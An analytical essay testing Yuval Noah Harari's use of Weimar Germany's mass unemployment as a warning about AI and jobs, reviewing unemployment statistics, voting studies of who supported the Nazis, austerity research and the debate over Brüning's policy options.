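# Weimar unemployment, the Nazi rise and Harari's warning about AI and jobs

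## Harari's argument and the German events behind it

The Weimar Republic was Germany's parliamentary democracy from 1919 to 1933. It began after defeat in the First World War, went through ruinous inflation in the early 1920s and then a few calmer years, and ended in the dictatorship of Adolf Hitler, whose Nazi Party had been a fringe group as late as 1928. The republic's last three years fell during the Great Depression, when the number of unemployed Germans rose to about six million. Because this unemployment coincided with the republic's collapse, people often use Weimar as a warning about what mass unemployment can do to a democracy.

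The historian Yuval Noah Harari applies that warning to artificial intelligence in *Nexus* (2024), his book on information networks. In chapter 9 he asks whether democracy can survive the new technology. After discussing surveillance, he argues that automation may destabilise the labour market and that the strain may undermine democracy. His example is Weimar Germany, where the Nazis won under 3% of the vote in May 1928 and Hitler was dictator less than five years later. In between, unemployment rose from about 4.5% of the labour force to almost 25%. If "three years of up to 25 percent unemployment" were enough to bring a dictator to power in a country that had seemed to be doing well, Harari asks, what might happen when automation upsets the job market even more?

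As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. In 1928 Germany was, or seemed to be, a prospering democracy.
2. Three years of high unemployment turned it into a dictatorship.
3. Automation will cause bigger upheavals in the job market than Germany had then.
4. So automation puts democracies at risk.

Harari commits himself to some of the four more than others. He hedges the first with "seemed". He introduces the second as the usual explanation of the collapse, but then builds on it as if it were his own. He asserts the third, and repeats near the end of the discussion that the coming upheavals will likely exceed the mass unemployment of the early 1930s. He leaves the fourth as a question.

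There is also a gap between the second premise and the third, because upheaval is not the same as unemployment. Harari worries mainly about the turmoil of adapting. He expects new jobs to replace old ones and then disappear too, so that people have to retrain many times, with no income in between and a good deal of stress. Schools can't prepare them well, since nobody knows which skills will last. (His example is that a doctor's diagnosis may be easier to automate than a nurse's work with bandages.) He does not predict permanent mass joblessness, which he points out people have feared for centuries without it ever coming, and he thinks it highly unlikely that all human jobs will be gone by 2050. His warning is therefore mostly about people who have to keep changing their work, while the German comparison is about people who had none. Connecting the two requires assuming that repeated disruption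 wears down support for democracy in much the way that long unemployment did, if it did. That may be true, but the Weimar figures can't establish it.

Harari's "partial answer" to his question is about conservative parties. He says conservatives used to care more about the pace of change than about particular policies, and wanted to keep what works and change it slowly. In the 2010s and early 2020s, many of their parties turned into radical ones that attack institutions, and he names the US Republicans under Donald Trump. He says nobody knows for sure why. One hypothesis he offers is that fast technological change made slow reform look hopeless, so conservatives preferred a revolution of their own to one from the left. He sees the same logic in the 1920s and 1930s, when conservatives in Italy, Germany and Spain backed fascists to prevent a Soviet-style revolution. This explanation differs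 from premise 2 because the decisive people are frightened conservatives, who may well have had jobs.

A page later, Harari withdraws much of premise 2. Unemployment in the United States also reached 25%, and workers' average incomes in many professions fell by more than 40% between 1929 and 1933, yet the country adopted Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal and stayed a democracy. Weimar, he writes, did not collapse "just because of three years of high unemployment", but also because it was a new democracy without robust institutions or deep support. He argues that democracies are more flexible than totalitarian regimes because they can notice and correct their own mistakes. Those that came through the turbulent 1960s adapted to the computer revolution far better than communist Eastern Europe did. On a fair reading, the chapter gives a conditional warning that job upheaval is dangerous to democracies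 whose institutions are weak or whose conservatives give up on them.

His worry about jobs is older than *Nexus*, and it used to be starker. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, an essay for the *Atlantic*, Harari (2018) wrote that a "useless class" might emerge by 2050, partly for lack of jobs or education and partly because people would run out of the mental stamina to keep learning new skills. The essay also describes a political mechanism that the Weimar passage lacks. Many supporters of Trump and Brexit, he argued, still had political power but feared they were losing their economic worth, and they wanted to use that power while they had it. On this account, the fear of losing economic worth is enough to cause a political reaction, even before anyone is unemployed. He repeated the warning about a "useless class" at the World Economic Forum in Davos, in a speech published as *Read Yuval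 Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full* (2020). His example was a 50-year-old truck driver who loses his job to a self-driving vehicle and has to become a software engineer or a yoga teacher. By January 2026, in another Davos talk, transcribed in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he was describing AIs as immigrants who travel at the speed of light, need no visas and "will take many human jobs". That talk was mainly about whether states should recognise AIs as legal persons, with only a few sentences on jobs. The 2018, 2020 and 2024 versions all discuss retraining, but the first two put the most emphasis on a class of people with nothing to do.

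### From the 1928 election to the dictatorship

In May 1928 the Social Democrats were the largest party in the Reichstag, the national parliament, elected by proportional representation. A broad "Grand Coalition" governed with a majority until it broke up in 1930, which the historian Richard Evans (2019), in *The Weimar Republic*, treats as the crucial first step in the republic's end. President Paul von Hindenburg then made the conservative Heinrich Brüning chancellor. Brüning had no majority, so he governed through Article 48, the constitutional clause that let the president issue emergency decrees. Historians call this kind of government a presidential cabinet, and every German government from then until Hitler's was one.

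The Reichstag quickly lost importance after that. According to Evans, it had met on about a hundred days a year in the 1920s. It met on 24 days between March 1930 and July 1932, and on three between July 1932 and February 1933. The Nazis made large gains in the election of September 1930 and became the largest party in July 1932. Brüning's successors, Franz von Papen and Kurt von Schleicher, had no more support among voters than he did. On 30 January 1933 Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor of a coalition in which most ministers were conservative nationalists. After a fire at the Reichstag, the new government suspended civil liberties by decree on 28 February. The March election was only "semi-free", in Evans's phrase, because the government kept rival parties from campaigning. Even so, the Nazis won less than half the vote and needed their nationalist partners for a majority. By July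 Germany was a one-party state.

The table shows unemployment alongside vote shares. The vote shares come from Virginia Tech's *Elections to the German Reichstag, 1928-1933*, which rounds them to whole numbers. The yearly unemployment rates come from *Arbeitslosenquoten von 1921 bis 1940*, a table on a German trade-union history site that draws on a 1978 handbook of social statistics. The counts for 1932 and 1933 come from *Unemployment in Interwar Germany* (Dimsdale, Horsewood and van Riel, 2006), which Harari cites for his own figures. A British minister gave the 1930 count to Parliament (Hansard, 1930).

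| Reichstag election | Unemployment rate, average for the year | Nearest count of unemployed | Nazis | Communists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | 6.3% | – | 3% | 11% |
| September 1930 | 14.0% | 2.6 million (end of May 1930) | 18% | 13% |
| July 1932 | 29.9% | over 6 million (early 1932) | 37% | 14% |
| November 1932 | 29.9% | 5.1 million (September 1932) | 33% | 17% |
| March 1933 | 25.9% | over 6 million (start of 1933) | 44% | 12% |

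The general pattern fits Harari's story. As unemployment rose, so did the combined vote of the Nazis and Communists, who both wanted to end the republic, reaching about half in 1932. The timing fits less well. Parliamentary government had already broken down in the spring of 1930, when the number of unemployed was less than half what it was in early 1932. The Nazis' first jump, from 3% to 18%, also came well before unemployment peaked. They then lost four percentage points between July and November 1932, with more than five million people still unemployed, yet entered government less than three months later. None of this shows who cast the votes, since the unemployed could have gone mostly to the Communists while other people moved to Hitler.

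### What "25 percent" is a percentage of

An unemployment rate is the number of people without work divided by some base, and for Weimar both the count and the base are problematic. The usual count is of people registered as unemployed at a German labour office. *The Course of the Great Depression (1929-34)*, from German History in Documents and Images, puts that number at about 5.6 million for 1932. The rate calculated from it depends on the base used.

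The yearly rate of 29.9% in the table above implies a base of about 18.7 million (5.6 million divided by 0.299), which fits the number of employees, meaning people who work for a wage or salary. The German source labels its column *Erwerbspersonen*, the word for everyone in the workforce, but the arithmetic makes that label doubtful.

The whole workforce is a much bigger base because it includes farmers, shopkeepers and the relatives who worked for them, few of whom would sign on at a labour office. In *Interwar Unemployment in International Perspective*, Eichengreen and Hatton (1988) put Germany's average unemployment rate for 1930–38 at 21.8% in industry and 8.8% across the whole economy, so the economy-wide rate was about 40% of the industrial one. If the same proportion held in 1932, when the industrial rate was 43.8%, the economy-wide rate was between 17% and 18%. This rough estimate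 is probably low, since Eichengreen and Hatton think the economy-wide figures miss a lot of hidden underemployment on farms and in small businesses.

The trade unions' figure for 1932, about 44%, is the share of their own members who were out of work, so it uses neither the 5.6 million nor a national base. As Eichengreen and Hatton explain, union figures like this leave out most women and much white-collar work, and give too much weight to old-established industries. The German slump was concentrated in industry. With 1928 as 100, output of industrial goods was 46 in 1932 and output of capital goods was 35.

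So 17%, 30% and 44% can all describe the same year. People at the time had the same problem. In April 1931 a member of the British Parliament asked for German unemployment as a percentage and was told that the 4,756,000 unemployed were about 7% of the population, or 22 to 23% of employees (Hansard, 1931).

Harari's "almost 25 percent" uses yet another base. Dimsdale and colleagues give 24% for early 1932, with over 6 million unemployed, which implies a labour force of roughly 25 million. Their starting figure of 4.5% is for the summer of 1929, so the comparison runs from a summer to a winter. That matters a bit because the seasonal swing in 1932 was close to a million people. On the same base, the 5.1 million people out of work in September 1932 would be about 20%. Unemployment was catastrophic either way, but the rise from 4.5% to 24% is about the steepest one can get from the series.

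Unemployment was "25 to 30%" only in 1932 and 1933, and only as a share of employees, though that figure is often used for the whole crisis. The yearly average was 14.0% in 1930 and 21.9% in 1931. Among union members, the rate was already 33.7% in 1931. Some months were higher than the yearly averages, and a University of Oregon chart shows the national rate peaking at nearly 35%. "Three years of up to 25 percent" is defensible because of the "up to", but it would be wrong to infer that a quarter of the workforce was idle for three years.

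The choice of base also affects Harari's comparison with the United States. The American figure of 25% is a share of the whole civilian labour force, including farmers, so the closest German equivalent is 17 or 18%, rather than 24%. By that measure, unemployment was worse in the United States than in Germany, yet American democracy survived. This supports Harari's point about institutions more strongly than his own comparison does.

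The unemployment count is probably too low. German History in Documents and Images' *Unemployed Men Standing in Front of the Berlin Employment Office* mentions that women often did not register after losing a job, and that millions who kept theirs had to take steep pay cuts. After July 1933, official statisticians began to class people on work-creation schemes as employed, which immediately took 619,000 off the total. Part of the early fall in unemployment under the Nazi government therefore came from this reclassification, though it happened too late to affect any election in the table.

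### Was Germany prospering in 1928?

Premise 1 is the easiest to overlook, and economic historians have argued about it for decades. By 1928 conditions seemed to have improved. Unemployment averaged 6.3%, down from 10% in 1926, and the extremist parties were weak. But unemployment had been under 2% in 1921 and 1922. In 1929 it averaged 8.5%, and 13.1% among union members, although the Wall Street crash came only late that year.

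Dimsdale and colleagues trace the dispute to the Munich historian Knut Borchardt, who held that the German economy was unsound before the slump began. In his account, productivity grew slowly, while state arbitrators, who settled many pay disputes, let wages grow faster. This squeezed profits, and firms invested too little. Carl-Ludwig Holtfrerich disputed the productivity figures, but later work by Albrecht Ritschl supported them. Voth also starts from low investment and, in *Did High Wages or High Interest Rates Bring Down the Weimar Republic?*, asks whether the cost of labour or the cost of borrowing was to blame.

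Historians also disagree about when the downturn started. The conventional view is that it came from abroad, when American lending to Germany dried up. Peter Temin argued that spending inside Germany was falling well before that. Others contested this, but Ritschl found that domestic demand had peaked in 1927–28. If so, the German economy was already declining around the May 1928 election, more than a year before the crash that Harari treats as the start of the trouble.

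## How unemployment changed votes

The Nazi vote rose with national unemployment, but the party tended to do worse in districts where unemployment was higher. *Arbeitslosigkeit und Nationalsozialismus* (Falter, Link and colleagues, 2013, a reprint of a 1983 article) reports a correlation of 0.98 between national unemployment and the Nazi vote over the five Reichstag elections from 1928 to 1933, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Across districts, the correlation was about −0.25 in July 1932 and −0.45 in March 1933. For the Communist vote, the district correlation was close to 0.8 in both elections.

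The positive national correlation and the negative district correlations can both be real. The national figure rests on only five elections, and much besides unemployment changed between 1928 and 1933, so Falter and colleagues think it looks much like a textbook spurious correlation. They prefer to compare districts at a single election, which removes everything that changed for the whole country at once. But this could also remove an effect that is part of Harari's argument. If mass unemployment frightened people all over Germany, including in places where nearly everyone had work, the Nazi vote would have risen everywhere and a comparison of districts would miss it. The negative correlations are therefore some evidence against the idea that unemployed people turned to Hitler in large numbers, but they don't settle whether the unemployment crisis helped him.

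### Estimating how groups voted

The ballot was secret, so nobody recorded how the unemployed voted. Researchers know only how each district voted and who lived there, so they use that information to estimate how different groups voted, a method called ecological inference.

To get a district's Nazi share T, take each group's share of the voters, X, multiply it by that group's rate of Nazi voting, β, and add up the results:

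T = X₁β₁ + X₂β₂ + …

The census gives every X and the election gives T, but the βs are unknown. Here are two invented districts with the unknown rates filled in:

| | Unemployed, share of voters | Nazi vote among the unemployed | Nazi vote among everyone else | Nazi share of the district |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country district | 10% | 54% | 44% | 45% |
| City | 30% | 42% | 32% | 35% |

In both districts, the unemployed were ten points more likely than other voters to vote Nazi, but a researcher would see only the first and last columns of figures. From the country to the city, the unemployed share rises by 20 points and the Nazi share falls by 10. If that line continued, the Nazi share would be 50% in a district with no unemployed people and 0% in one where everybody was unemployed. The researcher could wrongly conclude that half of the other voters chose the Nazis and none of the unemployed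 did. The Nazi share fell despite higher unemployment because both groups were 12 points less likely to vote Nazi in the city than in the country, perhaps due to the city's strong unions.

The usual method, ecological regression, fits this kind of line. It gives the right answer only if a group's voting doesn't vary systematically with the sort of district its members live in. Falter and Zintl (1988), in *The Economic Crisis of the 1930s and the Nazi Vote*, use the method but concede that this assumption is often unrealistic. They try to reduce the problem by controlling for religion and urbanisation.

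Arithmetic alone rules out some answers. In the country district, the Nazis won 45% of the vote and 10% of voters were unemployed, so between 39% and 50% of everyone else must have voted Nazi. But among the unemployed, the share could be anything from 0 to 100%. The smaller a group is, the harder it is to work out how it voted from district totals, and in most places the unemployed were a small group.

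### Who moved to the Nazis

*Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler* (King, Rosen and colleagues, 2008) combined these arithmetic limits with a statistical model. It used results from 681 districts in six elections, from December 1924 to March 1933, and divided the workforce into five groups: blue-collar workers (31%), domestic employees and relatives helping in family businesses (20%), the unemployed (18%), the self-employed (16%) and white-collar workers (14%). It made separate estimates for six kinds of district, defined by whether most people were Protestant and how high unemployment was, so that a group could vote differently in different places. But it still had to estimate 30 unknown numbers per district from 11 known ones, and it had to use the occupations in the 1933 census for every election.

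They begin with the national swing. In most democratic elections, a party that gains nationally gains about as much in nearly every social group, and Weimar was no exception. King and colleagues take this swing as given and ask which groups moved more or less than the rest. That makes their results informative about who was unusual, but they don't try to explain why the Nazis rose from almost nothing to 31% of eligible voters in July 1932. (This is lower than the 37% in the earlier table because it counts people who stayed at home.)

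King and colleagues find that the unemployed were less likely than the average voter to support the Nazis. They leaned towards the Communists, and in Protestant districts also towards the Social Democrats. The group that moved furthest to the Nazis was the "working poor", King and colleagues' term for self-employed people such as shopkeepers, artisans and small farmers, along with domestic employees and relatives who helped in family businesses. The slump cut their incomes but seldom made them unemployed. King and colleagues explain the split by what the parties offered. Communist policies catered directly to the unemployed, whereas the Nazis supported private property and attacked big business, which suited people who had a shop or a farm to lose.

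Some of the estimates are hard to believe. In Protestant districts with high unemployment, the model estimates that about 75% of self-employed voters chose the Nazis in 1930 and over 90% in July 1932, even though this group ranged from village artisans to lawyers and industrialists. In Catholic districts with high unemployment, it estimates that the self-employed voted very strongly for the Social Democrats and the Catholic Centre Party. King and colleagues can't explain this result and suspect it may come from the method. The direction of the main finding is more trustworthy than its size.

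Falter and Zintl get less extreme figures using 865 districts and the older method. The table gives their estimates of the Nazi share of eligible voters in each group.

| Group | September 1930 | July 1932 | March 1933 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Catholic self-employed | 23% | 55% | 65% |
| Non-Catholic white-collar | 12% | 26% | 31% |
| Non-Catholic blue-collar | 13% | 29% | 36% |
| Catholic self-employed | 9% | 17% | 27% |
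| Catholic white-collar | 19% | 31% | 39% |
| Catholic blue-collar | 11% | 19% | 28% |

Here too, Nazi support was unusually high among the Protestant self-employed and close to the national average among non-Catholic workers, much as King and colleagues found. Since workers were a large part of the electorate, many Nazi votes came from the working class, even though the party did better among shopkeepers and farmers. Falter and Zintl think the middle and working classes turned to the Nazis for different reasons. Protestant middle-class voters left their old parties and mostly did not return, while workers who switched from the Social Democrats were casting more of a protest vote.

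The two studies differ on how the Catholic self-employed voted. King and colleagues find that they voted Nazi more than average, while Falter and Zintl put them at roughly half the average. Part of the difference may be that King and colleagues look at everyone in Catholic districts, some of whom were Protestant. Falter and Zintl's figures also seem inconsistent with each other. Their breakdown by occupation shows 11% of non-Catholic white-collar workers voting for the Catholic parties in July 1932, but their breakdown by religion alone shows only 0.1% of all non-Catholics doing so. The figures in the table above may well be off by several percentage points.

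Religion divided voters at least as sharply as class. Falter and Zintl estimate that 38% of eligible non-Catholics voted Nazi in July 1932, compared with 16% of Catholics. The gap had narrowed by March 1933, when the figures were 44% and 28%. The Catholic Church, which had close ties to the Centre Party, urged people not to vote Nazi. King and colleagues also point out that local welfare programmes linked to the Church helped poorer Catholics, and that the Nazis wanted farms to pass undivided to one heir, which did not appeal to families in the mostly Catholic south and west who lived off small plots. Catholics went through the same depression as other Germans but were less than half as likely to vote Nazi in July 1932, which is hard to explain if economic distress leads directly to extremism.

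White-collar workers may be an exception to the rule that the unemployed stayed away from the Nazis. When Falter and colleagues hold religion, urbanisation and the share of workers in a district constant, the Nazis do somewhat better where more white-collar workers had lost their jobs. Nearly all of this effect comes from Catholic regions, where each extra percentage point of white-collar unemployment went with about 0.6 points more for the Nazis in July 1932 and 0.9 in March 1933. Elsewhere the link was slightly negative in 1932 and almost nil in 1933. Falter and colleagues warn against concluding that unemployed white-collar workers voted Nazi, for the reason the invented districts illustrate. These workers made up only about 2% of eligible voters, too few to matter much nationally in any case.

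### The dispute with Frey and Weck

Two years before Falter's article first appeared, the economists Frey and Weck (1981) asked in *Hat Arbeitslosigkeit den Aufstieg des Nationalsozialismus bewirkt?* whether unemployment brought about the Nazis' rise, and concluded that it did. They compared regions with one another and over time, and found that higher unemployment went with a higher Nazi vote.

Falter and colleagues' main objection is that Frey and Weck had data for only 13 regions, the areas of the regional labour offices. Regions that large combine industrial cities with farming villages, which hides most of the variation that matters. When Falter and colleagues repeated the analysis exactly with their district data, unemployment had a negative effect on the Nazi vote, and it stayed negative in their other regressions whichever control variables they added or dropped. They also examined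 changes in the vote and found that districts with more long-term unemployed people in 1930 voted less for the Nazis in July 1932 than their 1930 results would have predicted.

On the narrow question of where the Nazis did well, Falter's case is stronger, because his data are far more detailed and the replication is a direct test. But the negative effect of unemployment on the Nazi vote is quite small. Adding unemployment to a model that already includes religion, urbanisation and the share of workers explains only another 1.4% of the variation in the Nazi vote in July 1932, compared with 13.6% for the Communist vote. Among the big cities alone, the correlation between unemployment and the Nazi vote in that election was 0.08, which is close to zero. In Falter and colleagues' most elaborate model, a small change in the set-up reverses the sign of the unemployment effect, because unemployment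 was concentrated in cities and its effect is hard to separate from that of urbanisation.

Districts with higher unemployment in 1933 already tended to be more Communist in 1930, with a correlation of about 0.75. So some of the pattern probably reflects where the left was strong before the worst of the slump, rather than how people reacted to losing their jobs.

Frey and Weck were also partly answering a different question from Falter's. Unemployment rose everywhere between 1928 and 1932, so with only 13 regions their result probably depends a lot on the national rise over time, which Falter's comparison of districts leaves out. Neither design can show how the crisis affected the country as a whole, because there was no Germany without the crisis to compare it with.

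### Could more jobs have stopped the Nazis?

Frey and Weck concluded that the Nazis could not have taken power without such a steep rise in unemployment. Stögbauer and Komlos (2004), in *Averting the Nazi Seizure of Power*, tried to work out how much lower unemployment would have had to be to prevent it. For each of 830 districts, they estimated how the vote changed with unemployment, real income and the previous election result. On average, a 1% rise in the unemployment rate was associated with a 0.79% rise in the Nazi share. (A note under their table says 0.08%, which looks like the figure for the Communists.) In some districts, though, the relationship was negative.

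They then simulated a policy that pays firms to hire people in the districts where unemployment had helped the Nazis, funded entirely by taxing employment in the districts where it had not. Cutting unemployment in the first set of districts by 2.3% before the July 1932 election would have denied the Nazis and Communists their joint majority. Keeping it about 6% lower until March 1933 would have done so in all three remaining elections. Making the Social Democrats the largest party in November 1932 would have taken a 35% cut, at a cost of about 127 million Reichsmarks. The government set aside 135 million for its own job-creation measures that autumn.

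These numbers are implausibly large. With a 10% cut in unemployment, the simulated Nazi share in July 1932 falls from about 35% to 27%. Those eight percentage points were nearly three million votes, while a 10% cut in those districts means roughly 330,000 fewer unemployed, so each person put back to work would have had to change eight or nine votes. Relatives and shopkeepers might account for a few of those votes, but hardly for all.

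The problem most likely lies in the estimation. Stögbauer and Komlos have five elections per district and fit four coefficients for each party, which leaves very little information for telling a real effect from chance. Because they follow each district over time, the unemployment coefficient can also include the effects of anything that grew alongside unemployment, such as the Nazis' local organisation. The simulation then applies these coefficients to 1932, although they were estimated partly from the March 1933 election, so the simulated government has information about which districts will respond that no real government could have had in 1932.

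The costs depend on other generous assumptions. Stögbauer and Komlos assume that high real wages were the only cause of unemployment, that a 1% cut in wage costs raises employment by 1%, and that the new jobs and the new votes follow at once. Their 127 million Reichsmarks comes to less than four Reichsmarks a week for each extra person in work. The studies they cite estimate the employment response at between 0.15% and 1.36%, and at the bottom of that range the subsidy would have to be more than six times as large. They admit that the government may not have had the will for such a policy, and that hindsight makes it easier to design one. The exercise does show that the margin was narrow. The Nazis and Communists together were less than four points ahead of all the other parties in July 1932, so a modest shift in votes, for any reason, would have taken away their majority.

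### Direct and indirect paths

The evidence suggests that most Nazi support did not come from the unemployed, although the simplest reading of Harari's second premise is that people lost their jobs and voted for Hitler. The unemployed made up 18% of the voters in King and colleagues' data. If they had supported the Nazis at the national rate, they would have supplied 18% of the party's vote in July 1932. They seem to have supported it at a lower rate, so more than four-fifths of Nazi voters were probably not unemployed. Some unemployed people did vote Nazi, but the party could have become the largest in the Reichstag without them.

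Of the remaining indirect paths, the best supported is lost income among people who kept working. An unemployed family buys less, so the shopkeeper who used to serve it gets poorer while still in work. The strong Nazi vote among the Protestant self-employed fits this well, and it is the one result on which both sets of estimates clearly agree. Farmers fit too, though they lost income through falling prices, which came from the wider slump and not just from unemployment in the towns. In July 1932 the Nazis won 56% of the vote in rural Protestant districts with few workers and few unemployed. The party had published a detailed farm programme in March 1930, and King and colleagues find that its support among Protestant farm workers then rose sharply. Neither set of estimates includes shop takings or farm prices, so the case rests on who these voters were and what the depression is known to have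 done to them.

Fear of losing a job is harder to assess. If it had pushed people towards the Nazis in particular, blue-collar workers in high-unemployment districts should have swung to them more than most. In Protestant areas they swung about as much as everybody else, and some of those at risk went to the Communists. But that swing was still huge, and fear of losing a job may have contributed to it. Fear of Communism is also hard to assess. Unemployment helped the Communists, which may well have alarmed people with property, but the Nazis were strongest where there were few workers to fear. None of these studies measures what voters feared, so this path remains plausible but unproven.

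There is better evidence that voters lost faith in the governing parties. In Stögbauer and Komlos's estimates, unemployment hurt those parties more than it helped any other, and King and colleagues regard the national swing as the usual way voters punish a government in a depression. Falter and Zintl object that voters were oddly selective about which parties they punished. The Centre, Brüning's own party, kept most of its voters. The conservative German National People's Party was in opposition from 1928 to 1930, so voters had less reason to blame it, but about 31% of its 1928 voters switched to the Nazis in 1930. The liberal parties, which were in government, lost about 26% of theirs to the Nazis. Discontent with the government can explain why so many Germans wanted a change, but which party they turned to depended on their religion, their class and which parties they had trusted before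 the slump.

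## Other causes of Weimar's collapse

Voting patterns can't explain why parliamentary government broke down in the spring of 1930, or why Hitler became chancellor soon after his party had lost two million votes. Most other explanations for these two events involve unemployment, but to very different degrees.

### Defeat, Versailles and inflation

The oldest explanations concern the republic's first years. The republic began as Germany lost the First World War, and many on the right blamed the defeat on civilians at home. The Treaty of Versailles took territory from Germany and imposed reparations, and the hyperinflation of 1923 wiped out savings. The three parties that had founded the republic lost their joint majority in 1920 and never won it back. In 1925 voters chose Hindenburg, a field marshal and monarchist, as president.

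All of these causes were in place by May 1928, before the Nazis' rise began, so they can't by themselves explain it. Reparations fit the timing especially badly. A moratorium suspended them in the summer of 1931, and the Lausanne conference in effect cancelled them in early July 1932, about three weeks before the Nazis' best result in a free election. Reparations were also not crushing on their own. Ritschl (2023), in *Knut Borchardt*, an obituary of the economic historian, puts the trade surplus needed to pay them at barely 2% of national income. They became unmanageable because Germany had borrowed so much abroad in the 1920s that its other debts cost about as much again, and then its export earnings collapsed.

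In *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization*, Doerr, Gissler and colleagues (2022) directly tested whether the inflation of 1923 explains the Nazis' rise. They used the vote for a small party of inflation victims to measure how badly the inflation had hurt each city. Cities where that party did well did not swing harder to the Nazis than other cities between 1930 and July 1932.

The early years left the republic with few people who would defend it in a crisis, and with governments that were afraid to try some of the possible responses to one. They were a cause of the collapse alongside unemployment, and they help explain why a slump was so dangerous in Germany, but not why the republic failed when it did.

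### The coalition that broke over unemployment insurance

In 1927 the Reichstag created a national unemployment insurance scheme, funded by employer and employee contributions. It could support about 800,000 people, with a reserve for another 600,000. By the winter of 1928–29 well over two million were out of work, and the government had to lend the scheme money.

Hermann Müller's Grand Coalition included both his Social Democrats, who were allied with the unions, and the German People's Party, which was close to industry. The Social Democrats wanted to raise unemployment insurance contributions from 3.5% to 4% of wages, while the People's Party wanted to cut benefits. Brüning, then the Centre Party's leader in the Reichstag, helped draft a compromise that put off the decision, but the Social Democratic deputies rejected it and Müller resigned on 27 March 1930.

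Unemployment clearly contributed to the fall of Müller's government, since without it there would have been no deficit to fight over. But a dispute over half a percentage point of wages seems too small to explain the fall by itself. Hindenburg's advisers, including General Schleicher, wanted the Social Democrats out of power and had already sounded out Brüning as a successor. Hindenburg also refused Müller the emergency powers that he then gave to Brüning.

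As a safeguard, Article 48 let the Reichstag cancel any emergency decree by a simple majority. The Reichstag cancelled Brüning's first budget decree in July 1930. Hindenburg responded by dissolving the Reichstag, which the constitution also allowed, and Brüning reissued the decree. The government thus chose to hold an election that had not been due until 1932, and the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107. After that, the Social Democrats stopped voting to cancel decrees because they feared the result of another election. In 1932 the Reichstag passed five laws, while Hindenburg signed 66 emergency decrees.

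Evans treats the coalition's break-up as the crucial first step in Weimar's collapse, but Patch argues in *Heinrich Brüning and the Dissolution of the Weimar Republic* that the crucial turn was Brüning's fall in 1932. In Patch's view, Brüning meant to restore parliamentary democracy with fairly minor reforms once the economic crisis had passed. Even if Patch is right about those intentions, the system Brüning ran made each government's survival depend on an 82-year-old president and whoever could influence him.

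### Did austerity help the Nazis?

Brüning's decrees raised most main taxes, cut civil servants' pay and excluded many people from unemployment benefit. Between 1930 and 1932, spending fell by about 30% at the national level and 25% in the states, or by 14% and 8% after allowing for falling prices. In a pamphlet about the decree of December 1931, Hitler predicted that it "will help my party to victory".

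In *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (2021), Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues tested this prediction with spending figures for 98 cities and tax figures for about a thousand districts, over the four elections from September 1930 to March 1933. They followed each city over time and held unemployment constant. When a city's spending fell by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure typically varies), the Nazi vote share rose by about 0.42 standard deviations, with a wide margin of error (0.15 to 0.68).

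The cities that made the deepest cuts may simply have had the worst slumps, so Galofré-Vilà and colleagues test the effect of austerity in two other ways. First, they use Brüning's across-the-board cuts to national transfers, which did the most damage in cities that had depended most on transfers in 1929. When they use only the cuts predicted by that dependence, the effect is somewhat larger. Second, they compare neighbouring districts on opposite sides of state borders, which had similar economies but different state budgets. Across 1,080 such pairs, the Nazis again gained more where austerity was harsher.

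The evidence from taxes is weaker. A rise of one standard deviation in the income tax rate was associated with a gain of 0.16 standard deviations in the Nazi vote between 1930 and March 1933, but only half that when the comparison stops in 1932. For wage taxes, the effect up to 1932 is almost zero, so the result depends on the March 1933 election, which was held under intimidation. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues also suggest that spending cuts increased Nazi support by making people suffer, because the Nazis gained more in cities where death rates rose. This part of their argument is the least convincing, since they report that mortality began to rise rapidly only after 1932.

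The study can't explain the Nazis' first breakthrough, because it starts with the September 1930 election, two months after the first decree. Its finding that the votes came mostly from Brüning's Centre Party is also puzzling, because the Centre's national vote was so steady. But the main result fits what is known about who moved to the Nazis, since the tax effect was stronger in rural districts and in places with many self-employed people and civil servants, who had incomes to tax or salaries to cut.

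Austerity was partly a consequence of unemployment, which reduced tax revenue and increased the number of people claiming benefits. It also harmed people who still had work. Some of its effect was therefore an indirect effect of unemployment, and how much it added beyond that depends on whether Brüning had an alternative.

### Did Brüning have a choice?

Until 1979 most historians thought Chancellor Brüning had an alternative to austerity. Borchardt then argued that he had almost no room for manoeuvre. A government in a depression can normally borrow to cover its deficit, but Germany could no longer find lenders. It also couldn't realistically devalue the Reichsmark, because international agreements fixed its value in gold. On this view austerity was how the depression reached German voters, and blaming Brüning for it makes little sense.

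Borchardt was still defending this position more than thirty years later. The historian Paul Köppen had claimed that France offered Germany loans in 1930 and 1931 and that Brüning turned them down. In *Eine Alternative zu Brünings Sparkurs?*, Borchardt (2015) re-examined the main evidence, a telegram from the German ambassador in Paris in July 1930. The French prime minister had suggested regulating short-term loans between banks, which would have done nothing for the German budget. When the ambassador said that long-term credit would be more useful, the response was rather reserved, but Köppen had left out the sentence reporting this. In March 1931 the same ambassador wrote that the talks kept returning to their starting point, the need for a full political understanding, without which French investors would not have the confidence to lend to Germany. Borchardt's argument about the loans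 seems stronger than Köppen's.

The case against Borchardt is stronger on the currency. Holtfrerich, his main critic, argued that Brüning could have followed Britain when it left the gold standard in September 1931. A cheaper Reichsmark would have helped exports and made further wage and price cuts less necessary. *The Borchardt Hypothesis*, by Ho, Lin and Yeh, simulates a similar policy with a model of the German economy. It estimates that if the Reichsmark had floated, unemployment would have risen by about 0.5 million between 1930 and 1932 instead of 2.5 million, with inflation never above 5% a year.

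The estimated benefit of floating the mark is enormous, but it depends on Germany's foreign debts. Devaluation makes debts in foreign money more expensive to repay, and in the model it stops helping once foreign debt exceeds about 13 times the net worth of German firms. Ho and colleagues put the ratio at 6 for commercial debt alone, but say that including reparations would raise it to around 12, at a time when German share prices were falling fast. They conclude that floating would have needed the creditors' cooperation. Their estimate also covers the whole period, so Brüning would have had to act long before Britain floated the pound in September 1931, when more than four million Germans were already unemployed.

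Ritschl adds a political obstacle to abandoning austerity. The Young Plan, the 1930 reparations agreement, carried the threat of sanctions, including a new military occupation of the Rhineland. In his view, the real alternative to Brüning's austerity was to tear up the plan and govern with the extreme right, as the former central banker Hjalmar Schacht was urging in 1931. Brüning refused to do this. If Ritschl is right, that alternative might have brought the Nazis into government sooner.

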